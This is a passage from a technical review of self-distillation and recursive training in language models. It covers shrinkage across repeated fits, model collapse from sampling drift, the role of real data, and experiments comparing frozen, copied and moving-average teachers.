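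The stop-gradient carries over to language models, as do labels and real data if the developer has them. But SimSiam's ablations show that the stop-gradient guarantees little by itself. A penalty like LeJEPA's is harder to transfer because it would have to keep answers to different questions apart without distorting them, and many questions have the same right answer.

A language model, instead, has already been trained. Its answers already differ from question to question, and in Han and colleagues' tests most of them survived the perturbation even before further training. In the two-weight model with $c = 2$, a small initial gap also meant little drift. A network with random weights does not start with this advantage.

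But starting from trained weights protects against collapse less than a predictor does, because nothing renews that protection as training continues. The medical image model that learned to answer "Yes" to every question had also started from trained weights, although its loss had no stop-gradient.

The closest test among image generators is *PE-OPSD* (2026), which fine-tunes a trained model to draw from a plain prompt what it would draw from an improved one. It uses no predictor, and its runs differ only in how fast the target copy follows the model. A frozen copy worked as well as any other target early on but led to a lower maximum score. The best results over 500 steps came from a moving average with $\alpha = 0.001$, and $\alpha = 0.01$ was slightly worse. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss fell quickly, but the images filled with artefacts and scored below those of the model before fine-tuning.

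## Repeated self-distillation: shrinkage and random drift

Some developers train in rounds: they freeze the model, generate targets with it, fit a model to those targets, and repeat with the newly fitted model. This is periodic copying with a complete fit before every refresh, so in the one-weight model each round multiplies the weight by $b/a$. Ordinary self-distillation uses the same prompt for the target and the prediction, so $a = b$, the factor is 1, and each round should reproduce the previous model.

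In practice the answers do change, for two reasons. A penalty on the weights makes each fit fall a little short of its targets, and the shortfalls compound from round to round. Sampling the targets adds random error, which later rounds copy.

### Each fit falls a little short

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses shrinkage in kernel ridge regression, which fits a function to data while penalising large or rough functions. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel ridge regression.

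Any set of labels for $K$ training points is a sum of $K$ patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $d$, which is large if the function can produce the pattern at little cost in penalty. Let $z$ be the amount of one pattern in the targets and $\hat z$ the amount in the fitted predictions. For each pattern, training minimises

$$(\hat z - z)^2 + \frac{c}{d}\,\hat z^2,$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty (not of the cue weight, which had the same letter). Setting the derivative to zero gives

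$$\hat z = \frac{d}{d+c}\,z.$$

The first fit is to the original labels and each later one is to the previous fit's predictions, so $k$ fits multiply the pattern by $\big(d/(d+c)\big)^k$. The table shows what remains of three patterns when $c = 1$. The last column is for the case where the true answer is 3 units of the first pattern and none of the others, and the labels add random noise of variance 1 to each of the three.

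| Fits | $d = 9$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 0.1$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the labels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.0008 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | Almost 0 | 3.94 |

The second fit helps because it removes more noise than signal. From the third fit on, the loss of signal outweighs the reduction in noise, and the error eventually approaches 9, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The number of rounds that help depends on the data. If the true answer were 5 units instead of 3, the second fit would increase the error.

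A single fit with a larger penalty doesn't have quite the same effect as repeated fits. However large $c$ is, one fit cannot shrink the weakest pattern more than 90 times as much as the strongest, because 90 is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Two fits with $c = 1$ shrink it 98 times as much, and three shrink it 970 times as much. In this example the best single fit has an error of 1.07, slightly above the 1.04 for two rounds. Mobahi and colleagues conclude that stopping one fit early, which acts like a larger $c$, cannot replace self-distillation.

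The full analysis holds the training error of each fit constant, rather than the penalty, so the penalty has to rise as the targets shrink. After a finite number of rounds, the targets' mean square falls below the allowed error. Predicting zero everywhere then satisfies the error limit, and the model collapses to zero. In an illustration with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, this happened after four fits.

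Mobahi and colleagues also trained image classifiers for more than ten rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy first rose and then fell, as the theory suggests. They saw similar results with cross-entropy, a loss the theory doesn't cover.

In a fine-tuned language model, the shrinkage may be toward the starting model rather than toward zero. If every round trains a fresh LoRA adapter with a penalty on its weights, the penalty pulls the fit toward the starting model. The same algebra then applies to the difference from the starting model's answers, so repeated rounds would gradually undo what earlier training had changed.

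### Rounds that keep the original labels

The shrinkage stops if every round also sees the original labels. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, use the target

$$\xi \times \text{previous prediction} + (1-\xi)\times\text{label}.$$

With a constant $\xi$ between 0 and 1, the remaining share of each pattern settles at $d/\big(d + c/(1-\xi)\big)$. For $\xi = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, this gives 0.82, 0.33 and 0.048 for the three patterns. A single fit with $c = 2$ gives exactly the same values, so a developer could get the result of endless rounds with a constant mixture by changing the penalty once.

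The gains come from choosing a different $\xi$ for each round, which lets the developer control the patterns separately. Pareek and colleagues prove for linear regression that the best choice of $\xi$ values can cut the error by a factor proportional to the number of independent directions in the data, compared with the best single round. The proof assumes that the directions differ in strength and that the true relationship lies along only one of them. If all the directions are equally strong, or the true relationship is spread evenly over them, one well-tuned fit without self-distillation is as good as any number of rounds.

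Their tests on real data also gave mixed results. On an air quality data set, the squared test error was 2.01 without self-distillation, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. On a data set about the energy use of household appliances, self-distillation did not help.

The best weights for the two air-quality rounds were $\xi = -0.9$ and $\xi = -16.2$. With a negative $\xi$, the target is the label plus a multiple of the previous model's residual (label minus prediction). This pushes the student away from its teacher's predictions, so the result is poor evidence that repeated imitation helps.

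*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that the expected error never rises between rounds if every round uses the best weight. But both studies rely on true labels, which a pure consistency loss doesn't use. A developer could use the starting model's saved answers instead, which would stop the shrinkage but also keep the mistakes in those answers.

### When the targets are samples

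The second effect occurs even without a penalty. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, (A), to a question with probability $p = 0.3$, and otherwise answers (B). In each round it writes $n = 100$ answers, and the next model's $p$ is the share of them that are (A). *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this process.

The new $p$ has an average of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Therefore

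$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\big] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,p(1-p).$$

The average stays where it was, but $p(1-p)$, which measures how undecided the model is, shrinks by 1% a round.

| Round | Average $p$ over many runs | Average $p(1-p)$ | Standard deviation of $p$ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.190 | 0.14 |
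| 69 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.46 |

If all 100 answers in a round agree, $p$ becomes 0 or 1, and every later sample agrees too. Every run eventually gets stuck this way, after about 120 rounds on average by a standard approximation. Because the average of $p$ over runs is still 0.3, the chance that a run ends at "always (A)" is exactly 30%, the same as the starting $p$.

Average accuracy doesn't show this drift. Suppose many questions all start at $p = 0.3$ and drift independently. Accuracy on a single try stays at 70% on average, but a majority vote over many samples goes from answering nearly every question correctly at the start to getting 30% of them wrong at the end. Robert and Qader call this narrowing "collapse". For a similar reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since nobody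 trains a large language model many times and averages the results.

Rare answers disappear first. Suresh and colleagues show that an answer that appeared $N$ times in the original data has at least a $1 - e^{-N/k}$ chance of surviving $k$ rounds. For an answer that appeared once, this lower bound is about 10% over ten rounds. An answer that appeared 100 times almost certainly survives ten rounds and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples.

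For consistency training, though, $n$ is the number of samples *per question*, so a data set with one saved response per prompt has $n = 1$. A model that could fit every prompt separately would become certain of each answer after one round. Shared weights reduce this effect by averaging over prompts that the model treats alike, but it is hard to know how many prompts that includes. Bias-augmented consistency training avoids accumulating drift because it samples its targets once. Repeating it in rounds, each with targets from the newly trained model, would introduce that drift.

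### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this kind of drift widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They were concerned about future models that train on web text written by earlier ones. A model first loses rare outputs (early *model collapse*), and later its outputs vary little and no longer resemble the original data (late collapse). They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but also to limits on what the model can represent and imperfections in how it learns.

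One experiment fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained each generation on the previous one's continuations of the same passages. The models got worse at predicting real text but kept part of what they had learned. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, they got only slightly worse.

This experiment doesn't isolate sampling drift. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability. That favours common text in every round, however large the data set. Later generations also produced some text that the original model would never have written, whereas pure resampling can only lose outputs.

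The two-answer process is the same as the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which gene variants spread or die out by chance in a population of size $n$. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) measured how far trained networks depart from this pure drift. Small networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts, because they give some probability to outputs they have never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted, because it favoured its most common outputs, and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds.

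Larger language models also differ in how fast their vocabulary narrows. *Break Step* (2026) runs self-training loops on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continues 4,200 prompts, a filter keeps 2,100 continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on them. StableLM-2-1.6B's vocabulary was among the fastest to narrow, Qwen3-1.7B's narrowed more slowly, and SmolLM2-1.7B's was the slowest.

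These loops reused the same random seed in every generation. The two-answer model assumes that errors are independent and so partly cancel. Reusing the seed can make successive errors point the same way, so a developer who fixes the seed for reproducibility may speed up the loss.

### How much real data is enough

Mixing real data into each round gives the model something to return to. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that retraining is stable if

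$$\lambda\Big(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big) < \frac12.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of the model's own samples per real example, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the data and the best model of its type, $\alpha$ is the curvature of the training objective at that model, and $L$ limits how much the curvature can vary between examples. If the model can represent the data perfectly, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\lambda$ must be below ½, so real examples must make up more than two thirds of the training set.

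The theorem is related to the one for performative prediction, but it assumes curvature only near the best model, so it guarantees convergence only when training starts near that model. With unlimited samples, the weights converge to the best model, and with finite samples they stay close to it with high probability.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-answer model with very large samples and a true $p$ of 0.3, each round multiplies the distance from 0.3 by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$, so any constant share of real data is enough. In experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, training also sometimes stayed stable when the condition was not met. One image model remained stable on CIFAR-10 with as many generated images as real ones. On a set of faces, the same type of model was stable for $\lambda$ below ½ but could get worse at $\lambda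 = 1$. Every model that trained only on its own output deteriorated.

The number of real examples matters more than their share when samples are few. Gilestro derives that $m$ real examples per round preserve about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the original diversity if the model's own samples greatly outnumber them. One real example per round keeps about two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep about 95%, whether the model adds 200 samples of its own or 200,000.

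Even when diversity is preserved, the probability of an individual answer can vary widely. If the two-answer model trains on 100 of its own samples and one real answer per round, $p$ fluctuates around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.27. Using ten real answers per round reduces the standard deviation to 0.10. Rare answers need far more real data. If an answer occurs once in 10,000 examples, a batch of 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of containing it.

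### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

Another way to limit drift is never to throw data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two policies in linear regression. If each round replaces the data with noisy output from the latest model, the expected error after $k$ fits is $k$ times that of the first fit. If each round adds its output to everything collected so far, the error is only

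$$1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{k^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first. The reason is that round $i$ contributes only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

The two-answer model behaves the same way. If the pool starts with 100 answers, 30 of them (A), and each round adds 100 new answers, the standard deviation of $p$ never exceeds 0.04, even though the original answers make up only 1% of the pool after 99 rounds. But $p$ has no tendency to return to 0.3, because the early errors stay in the pool and later models learn them.

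Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. They trained a new model from random weights in each round. The error on held-out stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to it. A purely synthetic data set of the same growing size still led to worse models, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't account for the difference.

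For an image generator trained on faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (2025), a critique of the debate, finds eight definitions in use, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit.

Later theory supports accumulation under certain conditions. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) extend the result to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, under standard assumptions. They also construct models outside those assumptions that collapse arbitrarily quickly even though the original data stay in the training set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an explicit condition for Gaussian distributions on how the model's share of each new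 batch may change over the rounds.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds in simulations that accumulating data across rounds helps when each round generates the same number of samples, but not always when the number grows. When the data included some real samples and the sample size grew as the cube of the round number, the final estimate was better than the first, even where it didn't converge to the truth.

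### Full distributions instead of samples

Sampling noise causes all of this drift. If the model is trained on the target copy's probability of 0.3, rather than on samples drawn from it, the best fit is 0.3 in every round. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) makes a corresponding point about simple models of word sequences, where the instability disappears as the corpus becomes infinitely large.

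Drift can also occur without full rounds of fitting. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that take each gradient step on text they have just sampled, so the target is effectively live. In the two-answer model, where the weight is the log-odds of (A), sampling (A) moves the weight by $0.7\eta$ and sampling (B) moves it by $-0.3\eta$. Every step moves the weight, even though the average step is $0.3 \times 0.7\eta - 0.7 \times 0.3\eta = 0$.

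They prove that such steps reduce the expected entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights over the range of the step. In the two-answer model, this holds while both answers have a probability above about 0.18. Expected entropy still falls under the same condition if every step is reversed, so that training makes each sampled answer less likely, because the steps still average zero and still vary. Unlike a complete refit, a gradient step never makes a probability exactly zero, so a model that has become nearly certain of one answer can still shift away from it after a rare sample.

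The noise vanishes if the loss compares probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the model also trains on its own samples, but the update depends on the log-ratio between its probability and the target copy's. When the two models are identical, that ratio is $\log(0.3/0.3) = 0$ for (A) and $\log(0.7/0.7) = 0$ for (B), so every update is zero, not just the average. Huang and colleagues show that the advantage over sampled targets persists while the two models are close. When they are far apart, the log-ratios can be large, and the noise can exceed that of ordinary training on the target copy's text by an arbitrarily large factor. Self-targets usually start close enough to keep the advantage, because a clean and a perturbed prompt often get similar answers.

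Training on exact probabilities doesn't prevent systematic changes. The shrinkage at the start of this section occurred with noiseless predictions, and errors in the fit can also accumulate. The temperature at which the target copy answers can cause systematic changes too. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) represents it with a parameter $\beta$, which moves the targets from graded probabilities towards a plain 0 or 1 as it increases. If $\beta = 2$ doubles the log-odds in every round, a $p$ of 0.3 falls to 0.16, 0.03 and 0.001 in three rounds, and a target that records only the most likely answer takes it to 0 in one. If $p$ had started at 0.6, the same rounds would have pushed the model towards certainty in the wrong answer. Rewarding a reasoning model for its own confidence can push it in the same direction. In the story-writing experiment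 of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error rose faster when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

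## How fast the teacher may move: experiments on language models

Most experiments that vary how fast the target copy changes in language models use on-policy self-distillation. The model in training (the student) writes responses from the problem alone, and the target copy (the teacher) scores them with extra context in its prompt. In an example from Robert and Qader, the problem is "What is 3 × 4?" and only the teacher's prompt contains the answer, 12. The loss is the same as in on-policy consistency training, with the teacher's better-informed prompt used as the clean prompt.

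The student may never be able to match its target, unlike a model trained on alignment pairs (clean and perturbed prompts). The mismatch with the teacher then keeps changing the student for as long as training lasts, and the student may copy traces of context it was never given. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found students starting their responses with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

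A small change to the one-weight model shows what a permanent gap does. Let the log-odds of the right answer be $f_\theta(\tilde x) = \theta$ without the solution and $f_{\theta'}(x) = \theta' + g$ with it, where $g = 1$ is the boost from seeing the solution. Start from $\theta = \theta' = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$:

| Target | Student's log-odds after 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
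| Copied every 50 steps | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| Live | 11 | 31 |

The live target stays exactly 1 above the student, so the loss remains at 0.5 while the student's confidence rises without limit. The student converges only when the target is fixed. In a real model, $g$ stands for anything that the extra context makes more likely, including writing habits unrelated to the right answer.

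### Copying at fixed intervals

*When Should the Teacher Move?* compares schedules for updating the teacher, using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model, and multiple-choice chemistry questions. At each step, the student generates four responses to each of 16 questions. To score a response, the teacher is given another of the four that reached the correct answer, or other feedback if no other response did. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. After 100 steps, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 210 held-out questions. The table gives the average accuracy on these questions and the token entropy at the last step. Token entropy measures how widely the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

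| Teacher | Accuracy (%) | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Run stopped at step 16 | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5 | 5.23 |
| Copied every 3 steps | 67.3 | 3.66 |
| Copied every 5 steps | 65.3 | 3.55 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 66.9 | 0.84 |
| Copied every 20 steps | 62.9 | 0.70 |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.42 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.5 | 2.25 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 71.3 | 1.86 |
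| Fixed | 69.7 | 0.17 |

With a live teacher, responses had passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. With a teacher copied from the student every 2 steps, the average response grew from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88, then stayed near the limit of 8,192. The researchers call this failure *reference collapse*, meaning that the teacher's weights are so close to the student's that they no longer keep the student near any earlier state. These runs had no accuracy test before the end, so the step at which accuracy fell is unknown.

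Entropy falls fairly steadily as the teacher slows down. Accuracy shows no such trend between 3 and 20 steps, and each schedule had only one run, so the accuracy ranking within that range means little. The rising entropy differs from the one-weight model, where a moving teacher makes the student more confident, so a self-reinforcing loop can evidently make a language model less confident as well.

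The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.04$ to match the average age of the teacher that copies the student every 50 steps. That teacher lags the student by $(50-1)/2 = 24.5$ steps on average, and the moving average lags by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = 24$. Since the periodic copy did better, they conclude that the complete freeze between copies stabilises training, not the teacher's age. The 100-step runs are weak evidence for this because each includes only one copy that can affect training, at step 50. The next copy falls on the last step.

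Longer runs changed the ranking:

| Teacher, 300 steps | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every 50 steps | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed at the starting weights | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Copied every 50 steps, then frozen from step 100 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Gated refresh | 80.9 | 80.6 |

The schedule that had performed best at 100 steps reached its highest accuracy at step 187, then fell to zero at step 189. The researchers trace the collapse to step 150, when the student was copied into the teacher while the student's entropy was about 0.98, nearly twice the run's average. The student was only temporarily unstable, but the new teacher trained it to stay that way. By step 189 the student was producing repetitive text, and later copies preserved the damage.

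The run that stopped copying at step 100 supports this account. It used the same teacher up to that point and never collapsed, so the later copies were probably necessary for the collapse, although we can't tell from this comparison whether the one at step 150 was responsible. With a copy every 50 steps, all three chemistry runs collapsed between steps 189 and 230, and all three biology runs collapsed between steps 120 and 170. A physics run did not collapse, and a run on tool use (choosing the right software call for a request) declined from 61.2% to 46.7%.

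The moving-average teacher failed more gradually. It moves only 4% of the way toward the student at each step, but it keeps moving even when the student is bad. Entropy climbed from about 0.7 to 3.0 over the 300 steps, and accuracy ended 8.5 points below its peak.

### Copying only after progress

The gated refresh in the last row is the researchers' own method. It copies the student into the teacher only when three conditions hold together:

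- At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
- The average reward over the last five steps, meaning the share of correct training responses, exceeds its value at the last copy by more than 0.05.
- The longest response in those five steps is less than 3.2 times the average length.

On chemistry, this rule made copies at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third copy was 0.844, so the next copy required a reward of 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

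This outcome follows from the rule, because the reward cannot exceed 1 and each copy requires an increase of more than 0.05. A run can therefore have at most about 20 copies, and every long enough run ends with a fixed target, though a better one than the starting model.

The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the run made six copies and collapsed at step 218. Without the minimum wait, the run made twelve copies and finished at 73.1% accuracy. Without the length condition, it made one copy early, at step 127, and finished at 77.1%.

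The researchers set the thresholds using the short chemistry runs and kept them for other tasks. The gated teacher again had the best final accuracy on biology, physics and tool use. On biology, it led the moving average by 1.4 points, less than one question on the 50-question test, and accuracy still ended almost nine points below its peak. So the rule prevented collapse in these runs but not all decline.

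Consistency training on alignment pairs has no reward that could be used to decide when to update the teacher. A developer could instead measure accuracy on a labelled set of clean and perturbed prompts, but the labels would be the kind of outside information that the method is meant to do without.

### Moving averages and frozen teachers

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new skills, using a teacher that sees an expert demonstration. They report that a live teacher made training diverge because the loop amplified small random changes in token probabilities. A frozen teacher was stable but consistently weaker, since it could not reflect what the student had learned. A moving-average teacher worked best, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05 in their main experiments.

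On mathematics, however, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports that a frozen teacher worked better than a moving-average teacher with $\alpha = 0.05$. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and the teacher saw a correct solution. With the moving-average teacher, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. The researchers attribute this to a confidence feedback loop: a model that can see the solution reasons briefly and without hesitation, the student learns to do the same, and the teacher becomes even more confident as it takes on the student's weights. This is the drift in the table for $g = 1$.

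They also tested whether the lost hesitation matters. On 100 hard problems, the model used an average of 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait" or "maybe" when it worked alone, but only 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words when given the full solution. They then fine-tuned it separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided responses and to 20.2% with the aided ones. Penalising the hesitation words during ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered accuracy, though by less than self-distillation did. This is good evidence that training on correct targets can still make a model's reasoning worse. Freezing the teacher limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. When the frozen teacher was given the full solution, the student still lost about 40% of its AIME accuracy.

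Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tried moving averages with $\alpha$ of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and found no single best rate. After 50 steps on mathematics, 0.01 gave the best results overall and 0.05 the worst. On tool use, the frozen teacher ($\alpha = 0$) was best, although 0.05 was competitive.

They then separated the effect of how far the teacher moves from the effect of how it moves. Every ten steps, the teacher moved a share $\gamma$ of the way to the student's weights and froze again. A share of 40% roughly matches ten steps of a moving average with an update rate of 0.05, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. The average in the table covers AIME and four other tests, including tests of science and logic.

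| Teacher, mathematics training | AIME (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.7 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| Moved 40% every 10 steps | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Fully copied every 10 steps | 57.5 | 72.9 |

Moving the teacher in jumps eliminated almost all the damage caused by the moving average. The full copy did better than the 40% jump, even though it moves the teacher further. These results, from a different task and model, support the claim in *When Should the Teacher Move?* that freezing the teacher between updates helps. However, the advantage over a frozen teacher is only about one point, and a 50-step run is too short to rule out a later collapse.

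### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Task | Loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | New skills and facts | Forward KL worked best | Moving average, frozen, live |
| *When Should the Teacher Move?*, 100 steps | Chemistry | Jensen–Shannon | Copy every 50 steps, moving average (0.04), frozen, moving average (0.1), live |
| The same, 300 steps, by final accuracy | Chemistry | Jensen–Shannon | Gated, frozen, moving average (0.04), copy every 50 steps |
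| *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* | Mathematics | Reverse KL | Frozen, moving average (0.05) |
| Wang and colleagues, moving averages | Mathematics | Jensen–Shannon | 0.01 best, 0.05 worst |
| The same | Tool use | Jensen–Shannon | Frozen best |

Some of the conflict comes from when researchers measure accuracy. In the 300-step chemistry runs, peak accuracy was six points higher with the moving average than with the frozen teacher, but final accuracy was about one point lower. Shenfeld and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best validation score, which favours a teacher with a high peak and hides any later decline. Run length cannot explain the results on mathematics, where a moving average at 0.05 had already done damage within 50 steps.

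The task seems to explain more. When Wang and colleagues trained on science questions from the same collection as the chemistry set, the student reached 72.3% on held-out questions with a moving-average teacher at 0.05 and 69.5% with a frozen teacher. So a moving teacher can help on these science questions, while a fast moving average hurts on mathematics. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* suggests that the difference comes from the variety of problems. The chemistry set contains six types of problem, so a student can drop its hesitation and become quicker at them. The mathematics set has 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use different ones. In the researchers' check, self-distillation learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind reinforcement learning with 512. They did not vary the teacher's speed, so the check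 supports only part of the explanation.

The gain on science also came with a drop on GPQA, a harder science test. Wang and colleagues' model scored 62.9% before training, 61.6% after training with the frozen teacher and 57.4% with the fast one.

Another difficulty is that "moving average" covers very different teachers. At a rate of 0.01, the starting weights make up 61% of the teacher after 50 steps ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). At 0.05 they make up 8% after 50 steps, and at 0.04 they make up 2% after 100 steps. The moving-average teacher that did best on mathematics was therefore still mostly the starting model, which fits the finding that a frozen teacher beats one updated at a rate of 0.05.

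The learning rate matters for a similar reason, since a teacher that follows a slow student hardly moves. *E2-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a method with a frozen teacher and one with a moving-average teacher on four models. The learning rate was a tenth of that used in the chemistry runs and by Wang and colleagues. After 360 steps, each method led on two models, by no more than one point. The two methods also differ in their loss and in what the teacher sees, so this is only weak evidence that the teacher's speed mattered less at this lower learning rate.

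The teacher's extra context affects how strongly it pushes the student, but the studies don't differ cleanly in this respect, because the teacher usually sees a correct response in all of them. Robert and Qader list comparing update rules with the same extra context as an open problem. They describe the schedule comparison in *When Should the Teacher Move?* as having no extra context, but that paper's appendix describes a teacher that sees a successful response, so the paper does make this comparison for one kind of context. A study that varies both the context and the schedule would help more.

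The direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain the rankings either. Wang and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence throughout, and the frozen teacher still won on tool use and lost on science. Rewards don't explain the rankings, because none of these self-distillation losses contains a reward term, although several methods check which answers are correct before choosing what to show the teacher.

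The studies also differ, less obviously, in which tokens the loss covers. Wang and colleagues normally leave out the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Including it helped on tool use, where the reasoning is short, but hurt on mathematics, especially with a fast teacher. This difference may explain why their frozen teacher raised AIME accuracy so much, while the frozen teacher in the other mathematics study lowered it.

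### Drift under a frozen teacher

Liu and colleagues studied a teacher frozen at its starting weights. They used no reward and averaged the KL divergence over the teacher's distribution (the forward KL). During training, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there, a pattern they call *entropy overshoot*.

A numerical example shows how the direction of the divergence can produce this. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two problems at some point in its response. One solution continues with method A and the other with method B, while a neutral phrase would fit both. The teacher has information about which solution applies, but the student has to give the same probabilities in both cases.

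| | Neutral phrase | Method A | Method B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first problem | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Teacher, second problem | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Student's best fit, forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Student's best fit, reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

With the forward KL, the student has to cover both methods, so it ends up less certain than the teacher. The reverse KL favours what is safe in both cases, which makes the student more certain. Both students are at the minimum of their loss, and neither is wrong about the problem.

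Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in training. With the teacher's context held constant, the forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's. The reverse KL curbed this increase but also limited exploration. A fixed mixture of the two weakened both effects. Their method uses the forward KL at positions where the student is more certain than the teacher and the reverse KL where it is less certain. It also gives less weight to small differences in entropy.

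They also changed what the teacher sees, replacing the solution with a solved neighbouring problem. The teacher then has to work out the current problem itself, and its text becomes more like the student's. On the same student responses, the forward KL between teacher and student fell from 0.155 to 0.115. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 44.5% before training, 44.6% after ordinary self-distillation, 46.0% with the neighbouring problem and 48.9% with both changes. The teacher was frozen throughout, so none of this improvement came from how fast it moved.

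Even with a frozen teacher, one part of the loss changes during training, because the student generates the text on which the two models are compared. The common per-token update leaves out how a change in an early word alters everything the student generates afterwards, so it is not the full gradient of a fixed loss. Shenfeld and colleagues tried an estimator that includes this effect and found no measurable benefit. For alignment pairs, the omission should matter even less, since a perfect match minimises the loss at every position, whatever the text.

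Wang and colleagues also prove that, of all models with a given success rate, the one closest to the starting model raises the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor. A teacher shown one particular solution instead raises the probability of that solution more than the others. Suppose the starting model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3 to two correct responses and 0.4 to a wrong one. The nearest model with 90% success gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, at a KL divergence of 0.23 from the start. A teacher shown the first response might give them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its success rate is the same but its divergence is 0.54, so a student that matches it drifts more than twice as far.

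The extra drift can add up over several tasks. Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, its mathematics score fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% after the last. With a moving-average teacher updated at a rate of 0.05, the model collapsed after the third stage and its score stayed near zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept more of its gains.

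### Warning signs

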